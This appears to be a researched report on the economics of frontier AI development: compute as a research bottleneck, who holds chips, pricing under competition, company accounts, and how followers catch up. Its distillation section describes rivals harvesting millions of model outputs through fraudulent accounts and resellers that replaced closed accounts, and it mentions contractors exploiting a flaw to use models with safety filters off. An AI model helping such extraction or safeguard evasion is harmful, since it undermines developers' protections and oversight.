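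Better algorithms can also reduce the computing power needed per trial. But a company in a race will probably use that saving to build a more capable model, and then it needs trials at the new frontier. In Whitfill and Wu's alternative model, the number of near-frontier trials depends on the ratio of research compute to training compute, which better algorithms do not change. A company could run more of these trials by increasing its research compute faster than the compute for its final training runs.

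Cunningham and colleagues suggest settling the matter by experiment. A company could give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute and measure how much each achieves. Because this would be expensive, they propose varying AI labour instead of human labour. An even cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

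The survey would probably do little to settle the value of σ. In the example above, doubling labour alone raises research effort by 46 per cent if σ is 2 and by 33 per cent if it is 0.5, and few managers could guess accurately enough to tell these apart. An experiment with AI labour could use a hundredfold increase, which by the same formula would multiply research effort by 30 if σ is 2 and by 2 if it is 0.5.

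### How much computing power goes on research

AI companies spend most of their research computing on something other than the final training of the models they release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

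| Company | Period of spending | Spending on research and training compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The remainder paid for trials at various sizes, but also for generating training data, basic research and models that the companies never released. The share that OpenAI spent on trials alone was therefore at most about 90 per cent. These shares measure spending rather than computing work done, and Denain and Wu note that chips stand idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

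The individual figures are rough. Epoch AI based its OpenAI estimate on documents the company had shown investors in September 2024, so the last quarter was a projection. Epoch AI also had to guess how many years OpenAI had spread its research costs over. MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one family of video models. Without those models, the share would be about 12 per cent.

The large share of spending that goes to research shows that companies find experiments worth paying for. It doesn't show whether labour could replace them, because spending shares reflect what a little more of each input is worth today, whereas automation might multiply the supply of labour a hundredfold. Automated researchers also need chips to run on, so a company with a fixed stock has to divide it between running the researchers and testing their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues found no published figures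 on how companies divide their chips between the two.

### Who has the chips

The latest comparable estimates of how much computing power each developer uses are for December 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives each total as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips.

| Developer | H100 equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
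| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind in computing power is well within the margin of error. A company's total computing power is also a poor measure of its research. OpenAI used roughly half of its computing power in 2025 to serve customers, so a company with less computing power and fewer customers could have run as many experiments.

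The evidence for the end of 2026 is mostly plans and forecasts of electrical capacity. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites third-party forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 GW a year later. That may be too high for Anthropic. The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource* reports that people familiar with the company's plans expect it to have more than 3.5 GW this year and say it aims to double that next year. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* reports that SpaceX had 1.7 GW at the end of September and expected 2.5 to 3 GW by the end of December. Anthropic rents some of this capacity. Google DeepMind's capacity is the hardest to estimate, because Google divides its chips among DeepMind, its other products and its cloud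 customers.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their computing power, partly from companies that compete with them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, and that Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. From early 2027, either side can cancel Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX on 90 days' notice. A company that depends on such contracts could lose computing power just when it seems likely to overtake the competitor it rents from. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* describes Anthropic's plan to reduce this dependence by leasing computing capacity in data centres that other partners run for it.

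The differences between countries are larger. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the total, or roughly a million H100 equivalents, which is fewer than OpenAI alone was using.

### Why money does not immediately buy more

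Total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*), but the growth seems to be slowing. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has risen only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 (You, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*). If that continues, the growth of the total stock will fall towards the same rate. Total computing power grew 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). The supply of AI researchers may therefore be growing faster than the supply of trials, which would make a bottleneck more likely if the two are complements.

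Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, said in September that finding enough computing power was "very clearly the bottleneck for all of our progress". Electricity is one of the main constraints. A grid connection can take years, so companies are buying their own gas generators, which are also scarce. Cybernews' *SpaceX and Anthropic are turning to gas to power AI* (2026) cites a report that Anthropic paid about $3.4 billion to take over another company's commitments for 1.7 GW of generators. Skilled labour is also short. The builders of a data centre for Anthropic in upstate New York had to compete for electricians with the builders of a football stadium. Anthropic will now consider sites as small as 50 megawatts, a seventieth of the capacity it expected this year.

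AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, nearly all of which comes from three manufacturers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. A project that doubles its chip orders must wait for suppliers like these to expand production, unless it outbids another buyer. It must also divide its chips between research and serving customers. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. Anthropic has already had to restrict free use and raise some prices because it lacked computing power.

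American export controls also bar Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips. Smuggling only partly makes up for this. Epoch AI cites an estimate that more than 100,000 restricted Nvidia chips reached China in 2024, but closing the gap with the large American owners would take millions. Chinese companies can also rent computing power abroad, and Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI chips in China. The controls may change. In April 2026, Nvidia was preparing to sell China its H200, which is more advanced than the chips it had been allowed to export.

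### Could the largest holder keep its share?

A stock of chips quickly loses importance when the world total grows this fast. If a project with 15 per cent of the world's computing power stops buying and the total grows 2.6-fold in a year, its share falls to less than 6 per cent. By then, more than 60 per cent of all computing power is less than a year old. To keep its share, the project must buy 15 per cent of what the industry adds each year. Its position therefore depends more on its income, investors and contracts for future supply than on the chips it already has.

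OpenAI and Anthropic have been increasing their shares of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that together they had 15 to 20 per cent of the working total at the end of 2025. If they started from 20 per cent and quadrupled their computing power every year while the total tripled, they would have about 40 per cent after two and a half years and 80 per cent within five. After that, they could not keep growing faster than the industry. To keep quadrupling, they would need the whole industry's investment, already close to $1 trillion, to more than double every year. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

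Even this scenario has two companies at the top. AI 2027's earlier *Compute Forecast* projected that the largest two or three developers would have 15 to 20 per cent each by the end of 2027. One of them could get far ahead of the others in computing power only if it outbid them for several years in a row or they ran out of money. Google is in the best position to try, since it designs many of its own chips and could reserve for DeepMind the computing power it now rents to others, though it would lose the rental income.

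### Slower progress, but a firmer lead

If computing power limits research, an intelligence explosion driven by software alone is much less likely, and a project's lead in computing power matters more. Suppose one project has twice as many chips as its rival, and both have more AI researchers than they can use. Even if the rival steals the leader's best training recipe, the leader will still test twice as many ideas the following month.

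When labour can replace computing power, a rival can make up for having fewer chips with better algorithms that it keeps secret. With half the leader's chips but algorithms that are twice as efficient, it can run just as many AI researchers. If progress depends instead on the number of full-size trials, better algorithms don't help the rival catch up, because they don't increase that number.

Slow growth in the supply of chips also lengthens a time lead. If two projects each increase their computing power 2.6-fold a year, the one with half as much computing power reaches the other's present level in about nine months. If shortages held their growth to 40 per cent a year, it would take two years. Seven times as much computing power has gone to the United States as to China, and even at the faster rate China would take two years to reach the present American level.

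The differences among the leading American companies are much smaller. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI told investors in April 2026 that its computing power gave it a structural lead over Anthropic. It puts 2025 capacity at 1.9 GW for OpenAI and 1.4 GW for Anthropic. If capacity grows 2.6-fold a year, that gap is about four months of growth. Even so, Anthropic's best model was level with OpenAI's by late November, according to Parekh's figures.

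## What a lead earns in a competitive market

AI companies can go on buying computing power at this rate only if customers or investors pay for it. A company with a better model can charge more for each use, win customers from its rivals, and raise capital from investors. When a rival releases an equally good model, the company could lose both the higher price and the extra customers. Investors may be more patient, because they are paying for large profits they expect years from now.

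### What a rival's release does to prices

Suppose a law firm pays an AI company for each contract that a model checks. The leader's model is worth $10 per contract to the firm. The follower's model makes more mistakes and is worth $8. Each model costs $3 per contract to run. If the follower sells at cost, the firm gains $5 per contract by using it. The leader can therefore charge at most $5, because at any higher price the firm would gain more by using the follower's model. This leaves the leader a margin of $2, which equals the difference in value between the two models. Once the follower also has a model worth $10, the leader's margin falls to zero, even though both models are worth $7 more per contract than they cost to run.

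Actual prices seldom fall all the way to cost, because a rival can take the leader's customers only if it has enough chips to serve them, and chips are scarce. But competition still pushes prices down. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reports that OpenAI cut the price of one flagship model to a fifth of its previous price in July 2026 and that Anthropic took 20 per cent off Claude Opus in September. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters. That is only about 5 per cent of its second-quarter revenue, and customers' greater use of its models added ten times as much.

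Customers still pay a premium for the best models. Vercel's platform passes developers' requests to many companies' models. In August, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, processed more than half of the text on the platform, up from 13 per cent in April, but nearly two thirds of the money went to Anthropic. Developers evidently give routine work to cheap models and pay much more for work that the cheap ones do badly.

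No single model earns the premium for long. More than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old. Some customers of its older models must have moved to these newer ones, so the figure doesn't measure how many would have left for rivals without them. But it suggests that a company selling last year's model would lose most of its revenue.

### How quickly a fixed ability gets cheaper

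Researchers disagree about how fast that would happen. *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (Epoch AI, 2025) tracked the price per token (a word or piece of a word) of the cheapest model that reached a given test score. The price fell 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score, with a median of 50-fold. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues at MIT FutureTech, 2025) found a decline of only 5- to 10-fold a year.

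Epoch AI measured the price of a token, while Gundlach and colleagues measured the cost of running the whole test. Newer models often write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. If a token becomes ten times cheaper but the model writes five times as many, each answer costs half as much. Customers want answers, so the slower decline is probably the better guide to what a company can charge. An estimate by the investment research company Morningstar, which TechCentral.ie quotes, also fits the slower decline. In that estimate, the price of processing a fixed amount of text at a fixed level of performance fell from $17 in late 2024 to 50 cents in autumn 2026, or about sevenfold a year.

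Over the same period, the cost of running these tests on the most capable models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, even as the cost of achieving a given score fell. If a test costs $100 to run on the best model this year, next year some model will achieve the same score for $10 to $20, while the new best model may achieve a higher score at a cost of $300 to $1,800.

Falling prices hurt a seller only if its costs fall more slowly. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms alone cut the cost of a given level of performance by a factor of about three each year. Chips have also become cheaper, so lower costs explain a good part of the decline in prices.

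### How long a model takes to pay for itself

In a hypothetical example, a company spends $3 billion developing a model. Until a rival matches it, the model brings in an extra $1 billion a month, of which $500 million is left after paying for the computing power to serve customers. If the model earns nothing after a rival matches it, the company needs a six-month lead to recover the $3 billion.

But a model that has been matched usually still earns something, because the company keeps some of its customers. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that the model earns $100 million a month after that, until it becomes obsolete two years after its release.

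| How long the lead lasts | Profit if a matched model earns nothing | Profit if a matched model earns $100 million a month |
|---|---|---|
| Two months | −$2 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Six months | 0 | $1.8 billion |
| Two years | $9 billion | $9 billion |

The small income a company still earns after rivals match its model, $100 million a month, shortens the lead it needs to break even from six months to about six weeks. A company can therefore have good reason to develop a model that will lead for only two months, because without the model it would lose that later income too. The later income pays for keeping up but does little to finance a leap ahead. A project that spent $10 billion on the same market would need a lead of more than 18 months to break even.

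Development costs are also rising. If the next model costs $9 billion and earns as much each month as the current one, a company that earns nothing once matched needs a lead of 18 months, instead of six, to recover its costs. Short leads stay profitable only if the market grows as fast as development costs. So far the market has grown very fast. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 12 times what it had been a year earlier.

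### Does competition encourage research?

Economists have argued since the 1960s over whether companies do more research when they have rivals. Kenneth Arrow, in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), thought a monopolist has less reason to innovate. Suppose a monopolist earns $100 million a month and a new product would raise this to $150 million. The monopolist would gain only $50 million a month, because the new profits partly replace the old ones. A newcomer whose invention captured the whole market would gain $150 million.

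By Arrow's argument, an AI company with no close rival would ease off, which would help others catch up, and newcomers would pursue ideas that established companies neglect. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) recounts how Google's researchers published the design of the transformer in 2017 and a small laboratory, OpenAI, then used it to take the lead. This may be partly because Google had a very profitable search business to protect and OpenAI did not.

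Richard Gilbert and David Newbery reached the opposite conclusion in *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982). In their model the newcomer shares the market instead of capturing it. Suppose the monopolist again earns $100 million a month, but each company would earn $30 million if the newcomer entered. The monopolist would lose $70 million by letting the newcomer have the invention, while the newcomer would gain only $30 million. The monopolist is therefore willing to pay more for the patent, even if it never uses the invention.

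If this applies to AI, a company that got well ahead would outspend everyone else to stay there. But Gilbert and Newbery assumed that the highest bidder is certain to get the invention, and that blocking one patent keeps the newcomer out. Nobody holds a patent on how to build a better model, and a leader would have several rivals to block. Jennifer Reinganum showed in 1983 that when the outcome of research is uncertain, the newcomer may again have the stronger incentive. Computing power is the closest equivalent in AI to Gilbert and Newbery's patent, since a leader that reserves scarce chips keeps them from its rivals.

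Neither theory quite fits the present market, which has no monopolist. *Competition and Innovation* (2005), by Philippe Aghion and colleagues, considers companies that are level with each other. Suppose a company that is ahead earns $100 million a month and one that is behind earns nothing. Two level companies earn $40 million each if competition between them is mild and $10 million each if it is fierce. Fierce competition then raises the reward for pulling ahead of a level rival from $60 million to $90 million, but lowers the reward for catching up from $40 million to $10 million. So as competition increases, level companies do more research and companies that are behind do less.

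Aghion and colleagues expected innovation to rise with competition up to a point and then fall, in an upside-down U. They found this shape in data on the patents and profit margins of British companies from 1973 to 1994. The evidence from elsewhere is weaker. In 2013, Aamir Hashmi repeated the analysis with American companies and found that innovation declined slightly as competition increased.

The theory predicts that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI will spend heavily while they are level, and that companies further behind may be discouraged from trying to catch up. SpaceX looks like an example of such a company, since it rented Anthropic computing power that it could have used to train its own models, though it may simply have had more than it needed. Aghion and colleagues also found that the average technological gap between leaders and followers was larger in more competitive industries.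 Fierce competition may therefore keep investment high without keeping the companies close together. We can't use their model to predict whether such a gap in AI would become very large, because in the model a leader can never be more than one step ahead.

### A few companies or many

Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra argue in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) that the market tends to concentrate in a few companies. Their main reason is the cost of development, which a company pays once however many customers it serves. A $3 billion model costs 10 per cent of revenue for a company that sells $30 billion of AI services, and all of it for one that sells $3 billion. A large company also learns from its customers where its models fail, though OpenAI and Anthropic have generally promised business customers not to train on their data, which limits this advantage.

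Price competition can reduce the number of companies. If two companies each spend $3 billion on identical models and then undercut each other until the price only covers running costs, neither recovers its $3 billion. One may give up, and the survivor can then raise its prices. The economist John Sutton argued in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) that a market can stay concentrated as it grows if companies can attract customers by spending more on quality. A bigger market then leads the existing companies to spend more, rather than making room for more companies. This describes AI quite well, since revenue has grown many times over while three companies have remained at the front.

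Korinek and Vipra also worry about the ties between AI developers and the companies that supply their computing power. In the first nine months of 2026, 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue came through its cloud partners (ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*). Amazon and Google each own more than $100 billion of Anthropic's shares, supply it with chips and compete with it. Anthropic has warned investors that such companies could favour their own models in pricing, placement or access to computing power (NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*). Google can also pay for AI research out of its advertising income, whereas almost all of Anthropic's income comes from AI.

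Arbel and Tokson doubt that anyone can dominate the market for long. They point out that AI products have few *network effects*, which make a product, such as the telephone, more useful as more people use it. A lawyer gets the same answers from Claude whether a thousand or a million other lawyers use it. Many customers treat the leading models as interchangeable and choose by price and convenience. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge strong arguments on both sides and say that speed, cost or autonomy might still give one product a lasting advantage.

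How easily customers can switch depends on how they have set up their systems. When Anthropic had to block foreign nationals from its best models in the summer of 2026, it could comply in time only by switching the models off for everyone. Jan Karstens, chief technology officer of the software company Avantra, told ITPro that teams prepared to change supplier hardly noticed, and everyone else "had to scramble". In a poll of 500 American executives by the software company Zapier, 47 per cent said their business would stop working properly if its main AI supplier shut off service the next day.

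Anthropic is also becoming more embedded in its customers' work. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that over half of its larger customers now use both its applications and its platform for building software, up from about 30 per cent at the end of 2025. Existing customers spend about nine times as much as they did a year earlier. They may be spending far more with its rivals too, so this does not prove that they are tied to Anthropic.

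The third quarter was a rough test of customer loyalty. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 144 to 47 per cent. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes this partly to a run of models that users disliked and to the strength of OpenAI's Astra, though he mentions that seasonal habits may have contributed. If he is right, new business moves towards the better model within months. Yet Anthropic added more than $5 billion of quarterly revenue in what he calls a rough patch. The market therefore seems likely to have a few large companies, none of which can count on keeping its customers if it falls far behind.

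### What the accounts show

Anthropic published its accounts on 26 October 2026 in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, and added third-quarter results on 2 November. OpenAI has published no accounts. It filed confidentially for a share sale in June and will probably list by early 2027, according to Saini and Wang's *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs*. OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 leaked to the writer Ed Zitron, and Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* says that the Financial Times verified them.

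| Company and period | Revenue | Operating profit or loss | Status of figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | $0.39 billion | −$2.98 billion | Audited |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.59 billion | −$8.06 billion | Audited |
| Anthropic, April to June 2026 | $11.56 billion | $0.97 billion | Unaudited |
| Anthropic, July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | −$0.57 billion | Unaudited |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.07 billion | −$20.92 billion | Audited, but leaked |

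The annual figures for Anthropic come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. American rules require a company of its kind to include audited annual accounts in its prospectus. The quarterly figures come from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), which describes the interim accounts as unaudited. Estimates of annualized revenue, such as Parekh's, are also unaudited and extrapolate revenue from a recent period to a full year.

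Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104 billion, but about $94 billion of that was an accounting charge, recorded because notes that investors can convert into shares rose in value with the company (CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*). The operating loss, which excludes that charge, was $1.3 billion. It included $2 billion in the third quarter for a programme that matches employees' donations to charity, so the business itself was close to breaking even.

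Research spending is harder to determine for either company. Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on computing and infrastructure in those nine months, more than half of its operating expenses, but that total does not separate research from serving customers. The Information reported that OpenAI spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025, when its revenue was $4.3 billion. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how they divide their research budgets.

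Anthropic's computing costs have grown more slowly than its sales. For every dollar it spent on computing, it earned less than 70 cents in the last quarter of 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). The nine-month totals imply that this fell to about $1.72 in the third quarter. Anthropic attributes the fall to $5 billion of computing power that it bought at short notice, at much higher prices than under its long-term contracts.

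### Has competition raised investment or reduced it?

Anthropic has raised far more from investors than it has earned from customers. By the end of September it had raised $141 billion since its founding, compared with about $38 billion of revenue since the start of 2023. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that its shares began trading on 19 November, after a public offering and private sales that together raised another $107 billion. Most of the money raised earlier was still unspent. A company keeps the capital it has already raised even if a rival's release cuts the price of its models within weeks.

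Investors would have little reason to pay $1.5 trillion for a company if its rivals will match every improvement it makes, unless they expect the market to become enormous or one of the leads to last. Anthropic has encouraged them to hope for a lasting lead. By Mowshowitz's reading, its central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals otherwise. In its amended prospectus, the company adds that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. These claims help to sell shares, so they are poor evidence of how close that acceleration is. But they suggest that the prospect of a lasting lead is helping to finance the competition.

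Investment has risen sharply while AI companies have been competing. Anthropic's computing costs more than quadrupled in a year, and it has signed contracts worth about $895 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. Better AI would have attracted money even without competition, and no one can observe how much a single company would have spent without rivals. But the details suggest that competition has added to the total. A monopolist could have waited for cheaper long-term capacity instead of paying extra for $5 billion of computing power in one quarter. Anthropic has also said it wants the industry to slow down, but Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that it will not do so alone. If it keeps going because of its rivals, it is investing more than it would without them.

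This could change if investors lose patience. Some investors valued Anthropic at $2 trillion in October and at $1.5 trillion a week later, and by Anthropic's first day of trading the Nasdaq index had fallen more than 11 per cent since early October. Anthropic must pay about $70 billion under its contracts in the 12 months from September, roughly a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate. The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* puts the total due before the end of 2030 at $447.5 billion, which leaves an average of about $116 billion a year after the first 12 months.

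Tully calculates that Anthropic cannot cancel 70 per cent of the $630 billion in agreements it listed in October, so it would have to keep paying even if a price war destroyed its margins. If its revenue stopped growing and investors refused to cover the shortfall, it might have to sell its contracts or itself to a richer rival, and competition would then have made the market more concentrated.

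## How rivals catch up and what it costs to withhold a model

A company can charge extra for its best model only until a rival offers one as good. Rivals can read about the methods behind the model, hire people who know them, or work them out for themselves. They can also train on the model's answers, download the model if its owner has published it, or steal it. The company can block some of these routes by keeping the model to itself, but then it gives up the revenue from selling access to it.

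### Ideas and the people who have them

A published paper gives every rival the method at once. OpenAI released its first GPT model a year after Google's paper on the transformer. The leading companies have since become more secretive. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omits the model's size and training method, citing competition as one reason. But leaders can also learn from followers. DeepSeek, a Chinese company with far fewer chips than OpenAI, publishes many of its methods, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that the big laboratories still follow the academic literature.

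People who change employers take unpublished knowledge with them, such as which promising ideas failed. In 2021 several of OpenAI's senior staff left to found Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, so a small group needed about a year to build a serious rival. Researchers also move towards the companies with the most chips. Epoch AI estimates that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for purchasing power. The leaders may therefore gain as much from hiring as they lose from departures.

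Rivals can also discover a method independently, and a product launch makes this easier even if the company explains nothing. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first *reasoning model*, which works through a long chain of steps before it answers. OpenAI kept the method secret, but four months later DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, and Moonshot, another Chinese company, announced one on the same day. Arbel and Tokson argue that o1 had settled the main uncertainty, which was whether the approach would work on a large scale. Competitors could then concentrate on something they knew was possible. The same may have happened with AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small team of academics came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, with little public information.

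A rival that understands a new method still has to train a model with it. If training takes three months, a rival that learned everything on launch day would still be at least three months behind. Rivals usually have to run their own experiments too, as MiniMax's heavy spending on experiments suggests.

Some technologies spread far more slowly than AI algorithms. Arbel and Tokson give the examples of stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, in which leaders have stayed ahead for decades. Those leads depend on factories, enormous investment and manufacturing skills that are hard to write down. Rivals also cannot copy the computing power in an AI company's data centres, but they can copy its algorithms.

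### Training on a rival's answers

Distillation lets a rival copy a leading model's abilities without understanding how the leader produced them. The rival sends the stronger model thousands or millions of tasks and trains its own model on the answers. It can also ask the stronger model to write out its reasoning or grade the weaker model's attempts. AI companies routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using model outputs to build competing models.

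Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) gives the most detailed account of distillation by rivals. It accuses three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies used resellers that spread the requests over many accounts and replaced any that Anthropic closed. Anthropic says it traced the Moonshot requests through data that matched the public profiles of the company's senior staff. The report also suggests that a rival can begin copying a new model within a day of its release. When Anthropic released one during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to it within 24 hours.

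Later accusations have been similar. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, reported on 30 September that OpenAI had accused Moonshot of widespread distillation. OpenAI linked more than 15,000 users to the campaign and attributed a core group of them to people connected with Moonshot, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. Moonshot has denied developing its models this way. Three American security agencies published an advisory on 8 September. It names six companies, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). The earliest campaign the advisory identifies is DeepSeek's, which dates to at least late 2024 (eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*).

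Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and company documents and found that distillation from American models had spread from universities into ordinary industrial use. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, which carries the Reuters report, adds that distillation is not illegal in itself. In July, Chinese officials told American officials that distillation was a standard technique and that they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft.

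These sources show that distillation is common, but not how much of the Chinese companies' progress it explains. Anthropic uses its own findings to argue for export controls on chips, so it has an interest in a high estimate. Better evidence comes from an experiment by DeepSeek, which trained several smaller models on R1's answers. Epoch AI lists the results.

| Model | Parameters in use at a time | Mathematics (MATH) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
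|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the original | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled model | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled model | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled model | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Even the smallest model acquired most of R1's skill at this kind of mathematics, but on the four-choice science questions it did only slightly better than guessing. Distillation therefore seems to work much better for some abilities than for others. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* reaches the same conclusion and predicts the largest gains in fields where a company has not yet built its own training process.

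Distillation also needs little data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Epoch AI's rough guess is that distillation can make up for a severalfold disadvantage in computing power, but not for the tenfold disadvantage of many Chinese companies. To become good at long tasks, a model also has to learn from its own trial and error, which takes chips and suitable practice tasks. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington research institute CNAS, describes distillation as one of several ways Chinese developers try to overcome their shortage of computing power.

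A leader can make distillation harder, but its competitors may undo the benefit. Anthropic said that early evidence suggested its new safeguards had cut the data that distillers collected by 90 to 99 per cent. According to IBTimes UK's summary of a report in The Information, unnamed sources said that DeepSeek and Moonshot then turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which was easier to copy. No published evidence confirms this. If it is true, a company that protects its own model gains little while another sells one that is nearly as good.

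### Published models and stolen ones

An open-weight release gives rivals the finished model. They can run and retrain it for their own purposes, though they don't necessarily learn what data its developer used or how to make a better one. DeepSeek built some of its distilled versions of R1 on Llama, which Meta had published. Meta then reportedly assembled teams to reverse-engineer DeepSeek's techniques.

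Open-weight models also compete for customers. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, write that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot, can do many of the programming tasks that Anthropic built its revenue on. They think hardly anybody used R1, an earlier open model from DeepSeek, for economically valuable work. This competition could end, however, because it depends on developers choosing to publish their models. Meta has moved away from open releases, and Alibaba has shown signs of doing the same.

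Theft could transfer even more than an open-weight release, including the training methods and the records of failed experiments. The documented cases involve much less. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while he worked secretly with two Chinese companies. A jury convicted him in January 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in spring 2026 a few contractors exploited a flaw to use Anthropic models outside their assigned work. These included Claude Mythos Preview, then one of the company's most capable models, which was exposed for about two weeks. The contractors did not obtain its parameters, so the most they could have done for a rival was to distil it.

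### How far behind the followers are

Several organisations have measured how long followers take to catch up. Epoch AI has compared open-weight models with the frontier on its Capabilities Index (ECI), and Chinese models with American ones. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on computer break-ins for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The most recent figures are in Epoch AI's research collection, *Open-weight models*.

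| Follower and test | Period or date | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, ECI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models, ECI | January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Chinese models, ECI | From 2023 | 7 months (range 4–14) | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models, cyber tasks | Models from January to September 2025 | 6–10 months | AISI |
| Open-weight models, cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4–7 months | AISI |
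| Open-weight models, cyber index | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models, furniture assembly from photographs | September 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch AI |

The four-month figure depends on a generous definition of catching up. For each day between 1 January and 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the last date on which the frontier model was not clearly better. Because benchmark scores are noisy, it recalculated them many times from random samples of the results, and counted the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. When it required the open model to have the higher score outright, the average lag rose to six months.

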